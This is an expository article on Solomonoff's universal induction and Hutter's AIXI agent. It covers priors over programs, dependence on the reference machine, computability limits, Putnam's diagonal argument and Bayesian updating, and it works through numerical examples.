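# Universal Induction as a Foundation for Rational Decisions in Unknown Environments

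## Deciding well without knowing how the world responds

Universal induction is a theory of how to predict data without knowing the law that generates it. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff began publishing it in 1960. The candidates are all the hypotheses that a computer program can express, and shorter programs start with more weight. The forecast is the weighted average over all candidates that fit the data so far. Decision theory specifies how an agent should choose, given a goal and the probabilities of outcomes. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined the two in a formal agent, later named AIXI, which picks the action with the highest expected reward and uses universal induction to calculate that expectation. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but theorists study it as an ideal to find out what rational action in an unknown world would involve and how far practical learners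 fall short of it.

*Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) uses everyday examples to show the gap between decision theory and Solomonoff's theory of induction. A backgammon player knows the rules and the odds of the dice, so decision theory already settles the best move, computing time aside. A weather forecaster does not know the law that generates the weather. Solomonoff's theory covers that case, but only because the forecast does not influence the weather. A car driver faces both difficulties, because the driver does not fully know how the world will respond and the response depends on what the driver does.

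### The cycle of action and percept

At each time step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor commands and data packets and whose observations are camera and sensor readings. Its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a preset goal.

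The history is the record of the agent's actions and percepts so far. A policy π assigns a probability π(a | h) to each action a after every possible history h. An environment ν assigns a probability ν(e | h, a) to each next percept e after every history h and action a. The true environment is μ. A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every history, which is the product over all steps of the policy's probability for the action and the environment's probability for the percept.

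This notion of an environment is very permissive. Most research on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) assumes a Markov decision process, in which the next percept depends only on the latest observation and the current action. An opponent who learns breaks that assumption, because their next move may depend on a game from last year. In the general setting, the response may depend on anything in the history, and no shorter summary is sufficient for every environment. The setting still assumes that the agent is separate from the environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. This is accurate for a chess program but less accurate for a robot whose processor is part of the world it acts on.

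### Value, and the choice in a known environment

Rewards may go on for ever, and an infinite sum of them need not be finite. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1: each further step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by γ. The value of a policy π in an environment ν, from history h onwards, is then

V(π, ν, h) = (1 − γ) · E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

where r₀ is the reward of the coming step and E stands for the average over everything that may happen. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use the definition in this form. The factor 1 − γ keeps values between 0 and 1, so that a reward of 1 at every step has value 1 whatever the discount. Leike allows any sequence of discount weights with a finite sum, which includes an agent that simply stops caring after some fixed step.

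If the environment is known, finding the best policy is a matter of calculation. Write V(h) for the highest value that any policy can attain from history h. Then

V(h) = max over a of Σₑ ν(e | h, a) · [ (1 − γ) r + γ V(hae) ]

where r is the reward in the percept e, and hae is the history h with the action a and the percept e added. This is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Unfolded over several steps, it alternates: take the best first action, average over the percepts that may follow, take the best second action given each of those percepts, average again. The order matters because the second action may depend on the first percept. With finitely many actions and percepts, and with bounded rewards and a finite sum of discount weights, some policy attains the maximum in every environment.

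Take a device with two buttons. Button A pays 0.5 at every press. Button B pays nothing at its first press, but a lamp then turns green with probability 0.6 or red with probability 0.4. After green, every later step pays 1, whichever button the agent presses. After red, every later step pays 0. Let γ be 0.9. Pressing A for ever has value 0.5. Pressing B at once has value

0.1 · 0 + 0.9 · (0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 0) = 0.54

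and putting B off by one step gives 0.1 · 0.5 + 0.9 · 0.54 = 0.536. So the agent should press B immediately, even though a red lamp is a trap, a state with low reward that no later action can leave. With γ at 0.8 the value of B drops to 0.48 and A wins.

An agent that looked only at the next reward would press A every time. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) makes the same point with chess. If the only reward comes at the end of a won game, an agent that maximises just the next reward plays very badly, because almost every move brings the same reward, zero.

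Hutter allows two readings of the probabilities in μ: the environment may behave randomly, or it may follow a fixed rule that the agent knows only in part. The 0.6 in the calculation can therefore be the agent's confidence rather than a physical frequency. If the factory wired the lamp to always turn the same colour, and the agent is 60 percent confident that the colour is green, the value of B is still 0.54.

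### What the axioms of rational choice leave open

B is the better button exactly when the probability of green exceeds 5/9, or about 0.556. The Bellman equation takes that probability as an input, so the 60 percent must come from somewhere else.

The classical argument for maximising expected utility is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) restates for agents whose outcomes are histories. The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries over histories and relies on four axioms. Completeness means that any two lotteries can be compared. Transitivity rules out cycles. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. Continuity means that if one lottery is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some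 mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the preferred lottery is always the one with the higher expected utility. The theorem takes the probabilities in each lottery as given, so it does not cover choices where they are unknown.

*Choosing with unknown causal information* (2019) explains that Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem starts from a decision maker who has neither probabilities nor a utility function. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) describes the theorem's three components: states of the world, of which exactly one is actual; outcomes; and decisions, each of which assigns an outcome to every state. Anyone whose preferences among decisions satisfy Savage's seven axioms behaves as if maximising expected utility under some probabilities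 for the states.

This set-up assumes that the decision does not alter the state. An agent that acts on its surroundings can still satisfy this assumption if a "state" is a whole environment, meaning a complete rule for how the world would respond to anything, and a "decision" is a whole policy. For example, pressing B changes the lamp but not the wiring that connects B to the lamp.

Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, worked out a theory of this kind for sequences of decisions that affect the environment, and concluded that a rational agent with complete preferences implicitly has a probabilistic model of its environment. A companion paper from the same year, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, shows how little the argument needs. List the programs that may be generating the data. A bet is a list of payoffs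 r₁, r₂, …, one for each program, shrinking towards zero along the list. The agent accepts each bet, rejects it, or is willing to do either, subject to three conditions:

- Its verdict on a bet is the opposite of its verdict on the reverse bet.
- Sums and positive multiples of acceptable bets are acceptable.
- A bet that cannot lose is acceptable, and the agent definitely accepts a bet that is sure to win.

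So the acceptable bets fill one side of a plane through the origin. The tilt of the plane gives non-negative weights p₁, p₂, …. The agent accepts a bet when the weighted sum of its payoffs is positive and rejects it when the sum is negative. These weights, scaled to add up to one, are the agent's probabilities.

But the plane can tilt in any direction that keeps the weights non-negative. An agent that gives green a weight of 0.6 and presses B meets every condition. An agent that gives green 0.5, calculates a value of 0.45 for B, and always presses A also meets them. Because A never lights the lamp, this agent will never receive a percept that could correct its estimate. Even an agent that thinks green is almost impossible meets the conditions. The axioms rule out conflicts among an agent's choices, but a bad guess about the wiring doesn't create such a conflict.

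Treating the alternatives equally does not determine a prior either, because the probabilities depend on how one lists the alternatives. Sunehag and Hutter imagine a closed box that holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. If we first divide the possibilities into fruit and vegetable and then divide the fruit, with equal chances at each division, the carrot gets probability 1/2 and the apple and the orange get 1/4 each. If we instead give each object its own letter, each gets 1/3. Indifference therefore produces a definite prior only after someone has fixed a code for describing the possibilities, which in universal induction is a programming language.

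### Programs, complexity and levels of computability

A Turing machine is Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer. It follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. A universal Turing machine can run any program, including a simulation of any other Turing machine. The reference machine, written U, is the universal machine chosen for measuring the lengths of programs.

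The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and halt. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a program can print it with about 20 bits for the number and a fixed number of bits for a loop. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. By convention, no valid program is the beginning of another, which guarantees that the numbers 2^(−K) add up to at most one and so can serve as weights. Similarly, the complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that generates its probabilities.

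K depends on the reference machine. Replacing one machine with another changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the string, because a program for the first machine also runs on the second with a translator in front. But the translator may be long, and the problem of the carrot returns when we choose the machine.

A program may also stop, or run forever without printing anything more, and no algorithm can identify all such programs in advance. A complete list of the hypotheses that programs can express therefore has to include the defective ones, which are semimeasures. Under a semimeasure, the probabilities of x followed by each possible next symbol can add up to less than the probability that a sequence begins with x, whereas under an ordinary probability measure the sum must equal that probability.

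For instance, suppose a machine reads one random bit. If the bit is 0, it prints zeros forever; if the bit is 1, it prints a single 0 and then nothing more. Its output begins with 0 with probability 1, with 00 with probability 1/2, and with 01 with probability 0. The last two probabilities sum to 1/2 rather than 1 because the sequence ends after its first symbol with probability 1/2.

Quantities also fall into levels according to how well algorithms can compute them. A number is computable if a program can approximate it to any desired accuracy. The probability of ten heads in a row with a fair coin, 1/1024, is a simple example.

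A number is lower semicomputable if a program can approach it from below with estimates that never fall, but with no known bound on the remaining error. One example is the probability that U halts when coin flips supply its program. We can estimate it by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−n) to a running total whenever one of length n halts. The total rises towards the true probability, but we can't tell how far it has left to rise, because any program still running may yet halt. The lower semicomputable semimeasures are exactly the output distributions of machines that read coin flips as their input, so we can list all such hypotheses by listing all such machines.

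Limit-computability is a weaker requirement. A program's estimates must eventually converge to the right answer, but they may rise and fall along the way. For example, an estimate of the ratio of two lower semicomputable numbers rises when the estimate of the numerator grows and falls when the estimate of the denominator grows. In universal induction, the probability of the next symbol given the previous ones is such a ratio, and Leike proves that it is limit-computable but not lower semicomputable. One can stop the program at any time and use its current estimate, which will be close if the program has run long enough, but there is no way to tell when that is. If a number is not even limit-computable, no program on an ordinary computer can produce estimates that converge to it, and Leike takes limit-computability as the minimum requirement for an ideal agent.

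### From Solomonoff to the present theory

Solomonoff presented the idea at a Caltech conference and in a report, both in 1960, and set it out in detail in two 1964 papers. The central definition gives a string the probability that a universal machine prints it when coin flips supply the program. Andrei Kolmogorov arrived at the measure of complexity independently and published it in 1965. By 1968 Solomonoff had proved that the predictions converge to the true probabilities, but few people were interested, and the proof appeared only in 1978. Around 1970 Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, gave the theory its other standard form, a weighted mixture of all lower semicomputable semimeasures. *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments* (Hutter, 2003) therefore credits the universal semimeasure to both Solomonoff and Levin.

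The work described so far concerned prediction. Hutter's technical report of December 2000 extended the mixture from strings to environments, which respond to actions, and his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) gave the full treatment. The book's web page lists small cash prizes for solving some of its open problems. The largest, up to 500 euros, is for bounds on how well AIXI does after a finite time, described there as "one of the core open questions". In 2024 Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt published a textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which Meulemans and colleagues use as background for their extension of the theory.

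*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes a proposal to replace the unknown environment μ in Bellman's equation with a mixture ξ of all computable environments, each weighted by its simplicity. Bellman's equation solves the decision problem when the probabilities are known. When they are unknown, Bayesian statisticians use a weighted mixture of hypotheses instead. In this proposal, the hypotheses are Turing machines, weighted by Solomonoff's prior. The prior combines Epicurus's principle of keeping every explanation that fits the facts with Ockham's principle of preferring the simplest. It includes every hypothesis but gives more weight to simpler ones, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity.

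## Choosing the hypotheses and their prior weights

To build the mixture ξ, we have to choose which hypotheses to include and how much weight to give each one before any data arrive. These choices are easiest to explain for an agent that only observes. Suppose its data are a sequence of bits, which can encode any record of percepts. A hypothesis ν assigns each string x a probability ν(x) that the data begin with x. For an agent that acts, each hypothesis also takes the actions as input, but we still have to make the same two choices.

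Number the hypotheses ν₁, ν₂, … and give them positive weights w₁, w₂, … that add up to at most one. The mixture is

ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + …

No term in this sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least wᵢνᵢ(x) for every i and every x, a property called dominance. If a hypothesis has weight 1/1000, the mixture gives every event at least a thousandth of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. Most of the guarantees for universal induction depend on this inequality. In particular, a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins implies that if the data come from some hypothesis in the class, the mixture's forecasts converge to that hypothesis's probabilities with probability one.

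*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) recommends the smallest class of hypotheses that is sure to contain the true one, because every superfluous hypothesis takes weight away from the others. A statistician studying a coin needs to consider only its possible biases. A general learner can rule out hardly any explanation in advance, so its class has to be infinite. Its hypotheses can't all have equal positive weights, because the sum would be infinite. Spreading the weight evenly over a continuum doesn't work either. If the share of ravens that are black can be any number between 0 and 1, and all values are equally likely, then a share of exactly 1 has probability zero, and observing black ravens can never raise that probability. The learner therefore needs a list of hypotheses with positive weights that shrink along the list.

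### No computable predictor learns every computable sequence

The obvious candidates are the computable measures, the hypotheses for which a program can calculate the probability of any string to any accuracy. They include every deterministic sequence that a program can print, such as the binary digits of π, and random processes such as a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. There are only countably many programs, so a mixture over all computable measures exists, and by dominance it converges on every computable sequence. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) recounts that Solomonoff considered this mixture in 1964 and noted that it is not computable.

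The philosopher Hilary Putnam had published the reason a year earlier, when criticising Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic. Carnap's programme sought a formula for how strongly evidence confirms a prediction. Putnam wanted such a formula to pick up any computable pattern eventually and to be computable by a machine, but no predictor can meet both requirements.

To prove this, take any computable predictor p and build a sequence against it. Compute the probability that p gives to a 1 as the first bit. If it is greater than one half, let the first bit be 0; otherwise let it be 1. Show that bit to p, compute its next forecast, choose the second bit by the same rule, and continue forever. The program for this sequence is just the program for p with a few extra instructions, so the sequence is computable. But p never gives the bit that actually comes next a probability above one half,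 so it never converges on the sequence. (If a program can only approximate the forecasts of p, an accuracy of 0.1 is enough. Choosing the bit with the lower estimate keeps its true probability at or below 0.6.)

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple example. After n bits, of which s were ones, it gives the next bit a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) of being a 1. The first forecast is 1/2, so the construction makes the first bit 1. The second forecast is 2/3, so it makes the second bit 0. The next two forecasts are 1/2 and 3/5, so the next two bits are 1 and 0. The resulting sequence, 101010…, defeats Laplace's rule even though its pattern is obvious. A predictor that checks for alternation would handle that sequence, but the same construction would produce another one that defeats the improved predictor.

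Carnap's reply amounted to choosing a smaller class of hypotheses, containing only laws in which the chance of a symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. This excludes an example from Putnam's paper, a law by which the objects at prime-numbered positions are red. Putnam had argued that existing scientific methods could establish this law, so an adequate formula should too. Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously.

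Putnam also believed that only formulas like Carnap's had this defect. He argued that scientists propose hypotheses over time and can always predict with the earliest proposal that still fits the data. If someone ever proposes the true hypothesis, this method settles on it. Building on work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) objects that the method depends on an outside stream of proposals. A stream that contained all the computable hypotheses would be incomputable, and a Bayesian with access to the same stream would do just as well. Putnam's proof therefore applies to every method of prediction.

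### A class that contains its own mixture

The proof also implies that no program can list exactly the computable measures. If one could, a second program could calculate a mixture over the list, and that mixture would be a computable predictor that converges on every computable sequence. Leonid Levin solved this by keeping the programs that get stuck, since no algorithm can remove them all.

Computable functions provide a simpler example of the same approach. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions f₁, f₂, … that give an answer for every input. Then g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable and give an answer for every input, so it would be on the list. But it differs from each fₙ at input n, which is a contradiction. If the list may also include functions that give no answer for some inputs, this contradiction disappears, because g(n) has no value wherever fₙ(n) has none.

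For probabilities, the enlarged class consists of the lower semicomputable semimeasures. A program can list them all, and ξ is the weighted mixture over that list. To approximate ξ(x), a program can take the first s hypotheses, run each one's approximating program for s steps, and add up the current estimates multiplied by their weights. The total never falls as s grows, and it approaches ξ(x), so ξ is lower semicomputable. It is also a semimeasure, because a weighted sum of semimeasures is a semimeasure when the weights add up to at most one. ξ therefore belongs to the class, and it dominates every other hypothesis ν in it, meaning that it assigns every string at least a constant positive fraction of the probability that ν assigns. In *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, Hutter gives this fraction as 2^(−K(ν)).

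Ordinary measures cannot have this property. Under an ordinary measure, the probabilities of all strings of any given length add up to one. If a program approximates these probabilities from below, no estimate can rise by more than the difference between one and the sum of the current estimates. The program can therefore calculate the measure to any accuracy. Putnam's proof shows that the mixture over all computable measures is not computable, so with weights that add up to one, that mixture cannot be lower semicomputable either.

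Sterkenburg doubts that the benefits of the enlarged class outweigh its drawbacks. Some probability goes missing at each step, and the missing part needs an interpretation. It could be the chance that the data end, but a hypothesis could express that chance with an ordinary end-of-data symbol. It is also more natural to assume that the data come from a computable measure than from a semicomputable semimeasure. Finally, ξ(x) can be approximated from below, but the forecasts, which are ratios of two such numbers, are only limit-computable.

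Anyone who accepts incomputable forecasts could therefore use the plain mixture over computable measures, which converges on every computable measure and whose forecasts add up to one. Enlarging the class to Levin's adds an explicit procedure for approximating the mixture from below, but it does not improve convergence. Rathmanner and Hutter present the enlargement as a technical convenience.

### Random bits and explicit weights

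Solomonoff's own construction does not mention a list of hypotheses. It uses a monotone machine, a Turing machine that reads its input in one direction and writes its output in one direction, so that it can never take back a symbol. Such a machine need not halt and may go on reading and printing forever. Feed fair coin flips to a universal monotone machine U, and let M(x) be the probability that the output begins with x. Then

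M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where ℓ(p) is the length of the program p. The sum runs over all minimal programs whose output begins with x. A program is minimal if the output no longer begins with x when one removes the program's last bit.

Levin's construction is the explicit mixture

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x)

over all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν, where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that identifies ν in the list.

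A small machine shows why the two constructions are closely related. If its input begins with 0, it copies the rest of the input to the output. If the input begins with 10, it prints zeros forever, and if it begins with 11, it prints 010101… forever. When the input bits are fair coin flips, the output begins with 0000 with probability 1/2 · 1/16 + 1/4 = 9/32, and with 0110 with probability 1/2 · 1/16 = 1/32. A mixture of three hypotheses gives the same probabilities: a fair coin with weight 1/2, all zeros with weight 1/4, and alternation with weight 1/4.

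A universal machine works in the same way but has a codeword for every monotone machine. The first n flips spell out a given codeword of length n with probability 2^(−n), and the later flips are the input to that codeword's machine. So M is a mixture of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, where each codeword of length n contributes weight 2^(−n).

Mathematicians had long known that M and ξ differ by at most a constant factor. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) proved in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that the two constructions yield exactly the same family of distributions, apart from the value for the empty string. Every M is a mixture by the argument just given. Conversely, for any mixture whose weights a program can approximate from below, one can build a universal machine that reproduces it. A hypothesis with weight 3/8, for example, gets one codeword of two bits and another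 of three, since 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. If the estimate of its weight rises later, it gets another codeword. By a theorem of coding theory, the codewords never run out as long as the weights add up to at most one.

The weights 2^(−K) qualify because we can approximate them from below by searching for ever shorter programs. The explicit mixture with these weights is therefore the coin-flip distribution of some universal machine, though not necessarily the machine used to define K. More generally, choosing the weights is equivalent to choosing the reference machine.

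Some distributions outside this family also dominate the whole class. A universal machine can run programs of the form "execute p, but stop after n symbols", so a universal mixture loses some probability at every length. Wood and colleagues take a dominant semimeasure and alter it so that the first bit is 0 or 1 with probability exactly 1/2 each. The altered version still dominates every hypothesis, but no universal machine produces it because it loses no probability at the first symbol. Dominance alone is enough for convergence, and Wood and colleagues leave open whether belonging to the smaller family has any further benefit.

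### Does simplicity do any work?

Rathmanner and Hutter use the example of a watch showing one o'clock to illustrate the problem with following Epicurus's principle alone. It could be one o'clock, or it could be three and the watch is two hours slow, or it could be ten in the morning and a friend has set the watch forward as a joke. If every explanation that fits counts equally, the watch is useless. Occam's razor favours the explanation that the watch is right. Weighting each explanation by 2^(−K), where K is its complexity in bits, keeps them all but halves the weight for each additional bit.

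Rathmanner and Hutter also argue that the coin-flip construction is a fundamental justification of Occam's razor, because it derives a preference for short programs from indifference among strings. Suppose the world runs on some program of at most 100 bits, and all 100-bit strings are equally likely. If a program needs only 10 bits, the other 90 can be anything, so it accounts for 2^90 of the 2^100 strings, a share of 2^(−10). A program that needs 20 bits has a share of 2^(−20). These shares stay the same if the limit is 1,000 bits instead of 100.

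Sterkenburg has disputed this for a decade. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) recasts the argument in Bayesian terms and concludes that it cannot justify the razor, because the apparent preference for simplicity is really an assumption that the data have an effective (roughly, computable) source. The 2026 chapter adds that the proof of convergence uses only dominance. Any positive weights give dominance, whether or not they favour short programs, so it is unclear what Occam's razor contributes to the result.

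The link with program length is also looser than the coin-flip formula suggests. In *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015), Sterkenburg proved that one can replace the fair coin with any computable source of random bits that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. Together with the theorem of Wood and colleagues, this forms what Sterkenburg calls a representation theorem. Random input from any such source produces the same family of distributions as explicit mixtures with computable weights. If a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, for example, a program of twenty heads has probability 0.12, while a program of three tails has probability 0.001. The longer program gets over a hundred times the weight of the shorter one, yet the universal machines, taken together, still produce the same distributions.

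A defender of Occam's razor can reply that any prior on an infinite class must give very little weight to almost all hypotheses, including almost all of those with long descriptions. The weights sum to at most one, so fewer than a thousand hypotheses can have a weight above 1/1000. This is true for every reference machine, but it does not determine which hypotheses get the largest weights.

The other reply concerns the speed of learning. The bound on the mixture's total error grows as the weight of the true hypothesis shrinks, and Rathmanner and Hutter point out that other reasonable weights give roughly the same bounds as 2^(−K) or weaker ones. This is because 2^(−K) is never smaller than a fixed fraction of any other weights that a program can approximate from below. But this is the same dominance property, applied to weightings instead of hypotheses, so Sterkenburg seems to be right about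 the theorems. They show that weighting by program length gives error bounds at most a constant worse than those of any other such weighting, but not that the true hypothesis is likely to have a short program. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), a study of why neural networks generalise, reviews both positions and treats the dispute as unsettled.

### How much depends on the reference machine

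Let U and V be two universal machines, and let c be the length of the translator that lets U run programs for V. For every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c and M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) M_V(x)

This is the invariance theorem. Since c does not depend on x, the difference in complexity per symbol shrinks towards zero as the string gets longer.

But in the invariance theorem, the machines are fixed before the string. Suppose we instead choose the string first and build a machine to favor it. Let z be a record of a million coin flips. If the input begins with 1, the machine V prints z and then copies the rest of the input. If the input begins with 0, V runs U on the rest. V is universal because it can run any program for U with one extra bit of input. Yet V gives z a probability of at least 1/2, whereas an ordinary machine gives it about 2^(−1,000,000). The invariance theorem still holds, with a constant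 c of about a million bits. Similarly, for any short history and any next bit, some universal machine makes that bit almost certain.

Rathmanner and Hutter reply that the choice of machine matters only for short strings. This is correct with probability one for data from a computable measure, because all universal mixtures then converge to the same probabilities. But Sterkenburg notes that for any two universal mixtures, there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge to each other.

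A rigged machine like V looks like cheating, and Rathmanner and Hutter assume that the reference machine is "natural", meaning it has no such bias built in. A programmer could invent a language in which one letter stands for z, but a compiler that translates programs into the processor's own instructions would still have to write z out in full. They propose to count a machine as natural if some agreed machine can imitate it with a short program, but concede that choosing the most natural machine as the agreed one would be circular. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) calls identifying natural universal machines the most important, and probably the hardest, open problem in universal induction.

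The choice of machine can matter even when the translation between two machines is short. The philosopher Nelson Goodman defined "grue" as green until a certain date and blue afterwards, and "bleen" as the reverse. On a machine with these two colours built in, "all emeralds are grue" has a shorter program than "all emeralds are green". Translating between this vocabulary and the usual one takes little more than a date and a test, so program lengths on the two machines may differ by only a few dozen bits. But both hypotheses fit every emerald examined before the date, so no evidence before then can correct the difference in their prior weights.

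Rathmanner and Hutter suggest putting existing knowledge, perhaps all of science, at the start of the data, so that the string is long from the outset. This would help against moderate biases like the one in favour of grue, because a record of the colours of things contains few sudden changes, but not against a machine that someone designed with that record in mind.

Averaging over all reference machines instead of choosing one still requires choosing the weights for the average, and that choice is as free as the choice of a machine. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proved that a mixture of universal mixtures is again a universal mixture, provided that a program can approximate its weights from below. By the theorem of Wood and colleagues, it is therefore the coin-flip distribution of some single machine. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) lists dependence on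 the reference machine as one of the theory's two well-known problems, the other being computability.

### Is a computable world a restriction?

The class of computable hypotheses includes random processes as well as deterministic ones, as long as a program can calculate or at least approximate their probabilities. If the data are fair coin flips, for example, the mixture's predicted probability of heads approaches 1/2. Rathmanner and Hutter believe that every known physical system is computable in this sense.

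The class still omits some sequences, such as the one produced by applying Putnam's construction to ξ itself, so that the next bit is always the one to which ξ assigns the lower probability. This sequence is incomputable, and ξ never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked that nature is not, as far as anyone knows, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians".

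David Hume held that every inductive argument presupposes some resemblance between past and future. The philosopher Colin Howson argued that Bayesian arguments cannot avoid such a presupposition, because the prior supplies it by giving positive weight to some hypotheses and none to others. No prior can give positive weight to everything that might be true, so every prior restricts what someone using it can learn. In Sterkenburg's paper on Putnam, the restriction to computable or semicomputable hypotheses is an assumption of this kind. It is very broad, but it still needs a justification.

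The no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning lead to a similar conclusion by averaging. If three bits remain, there are eight possible continuations, and any rule for guessing them gets an average of 1.5 bits right across the eight, so no learner does better on average than any other. Rathmanner and Hutter consider this average misguided because it gives a chaotic world the same weight as a structured one. After seeing only black ravens, nobody thinks the next one is as likely to be white as black. That is a good reason to reject the uniform average, but it does not answer Howson, because the belief that the world has structure is itself an inductive assumption, even if everyone shares it.

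The universal mixture can learn to predict some incomputable worlds. For example, a coin's bias can be an incomputable number, as almost all numbers between 0 and 1 are, but Laplace's rule, a very simple program, can still learn it. More generally, Rathmanner and Hutter show that if some computable predictor converges to the true probabilities in a suitable average sense, then so does the universal mixture, whether or not those probabilities are computable.

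This suggests an argument that requires no assumptions about the world. Hans Reichenbach conceded that nobody can prove that induction will succeed, and tried to show instead that it succeeds if any method does. His version of the argument, based on limiting frequencies, failed to convince most philosophers, but dominance provides a better one. Suppose a predictor incurs a loss of −log₂ q bits whenever it gave probability q to the bit that then occurred. Its total loss on a string is −log₂ of the probability it gave the whole string. By dominance, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of predictor i by at most log₂(1/wᵢ) bits. If the predictor has weight 1/1024, the difference will never be more than ten bits, on a sequence of any length. On this reading, the hypotheses are competing predictors rather than candidate laws of nature. Limiting them to computable ones is then much easier to defend,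 since people can only use methods they can compute.

But by Putnam's proof, the mixture over all computable predictors is not computable, so people cannot use it as a method. Moving to semicomputable semimeasures does not solve the problem, because the mixture's forecasts are not semicomputable. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal method of prediction. The inequality still holds, however, and that is enough for Rathmanner and Hutter to describe Solomonoff's mixture as a gold standard for practical methods to approximate.

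The inequality also compares predictors on the same data, but an agent that acts on its forecasts partly determines what data it sees, as with the agent that never presses button B.

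## Updating on evidence and predicting

When a predictor cannot influence its data, as with the weather, the definition of the mixture already contains the rule for learning. After a string x, the forecast for the next symbol is the mixture's probability of x with that symbol added, divided by its probability of x. This ratio is again a weighted average of the hypotheses' own forecasts, but the weights shift as data arrive. Hutter (2003), in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, writes the shift as

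new weight of ν = old weight of ν · ν(symbol | x) / ξ(symbol | x)

Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis gains weight when it assigned the symbol that occurred a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight when it assigned a lower one. If it assigned that symbol probability zero, its weight drops to zero and stays there.

Suppose the class contains two hypotheses, "all ones" with a 5-bit program and "fair coin" with a 4-bit program. Their starting weights are 1/32 and 1/16, or 1/3 and 2/3 after scaling to sum to 1. Then four ones arrive. "All ones" assigns this data probability 1 and "fair coin" assigns it 1/16, so multiplying each starting weight by the matching probability gives 1/32 and 1/256, a ratio of 8 to 1. "All ones" now has a posterior weight of 8/9, and the predicted probability that the next bit is also 1 is 8/9 · 1 + 1/9 · 1/2 = 17/18.

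| Ones so far | Weight of "all ones" | Weight of "fair coin" | Forecast for another one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 9/10 |
| 4 | 8/9 | 1/9 | 17/18 |

The coin's program is one bit shorter than the program for "all ones", so the coin starts with twice the prior weight. Each observed 1 doubles the odds in favour of "all ones", so the two hypotheses are equally likely after the first observation. A single 0 would rule out "all ones" and fix the forecast at 1/2 from then on.

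A hypothesis can be confirmed this way only if it starts with positive weight. Laplace's rule spreads its weight evenly over all possible shares of black ravens, so after 100 black ravens it gives only about an even chance (101/201) that the next 100 will all be black. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) compares this rule with a prior that puts half of its weight on a share of exactly 1 and spreads the other half evenly. Under that prior, after the same 100 ravens, the hypothesis that all ravens are black has a posterior probability of 101/102. The chance that the next raven is not black is about 1/10,000, compared with 1/102 under Laplace's rule.

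This confidence can be misplaced. A fair coin produces four ones in a row one time in sixteen, and the forecast of 17/18 is then far from the correct 1/2. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) uses the same two hypotheses, with the fair coin as the true one, to analyze error bounds that hold with high probability. Since any single forecast can be badly wrong, the main theorems limit the total error.

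### Excess loss in bits

A predictor's total log loss on a string x is −log₂ of the probability it gave x. Dominance, ξ(x) ≥ w·ν(x), therefore limits how far the mixture can fall behind a hypothesis ν with starting weight w:

(loss of the mixture) − (loss of ν) ≤ −log₂ w

This holds for every string, so with a weight of 2^(−20) the excess never passes 20 bits.

In the example, "all ones" has a scaled weight of 1/3, so the limit is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. On an endless run of ones, the mixture's losses are 0.58, 0.42, 0.26, 0.15, 0.08 and so on, and their sum approaches this limit.

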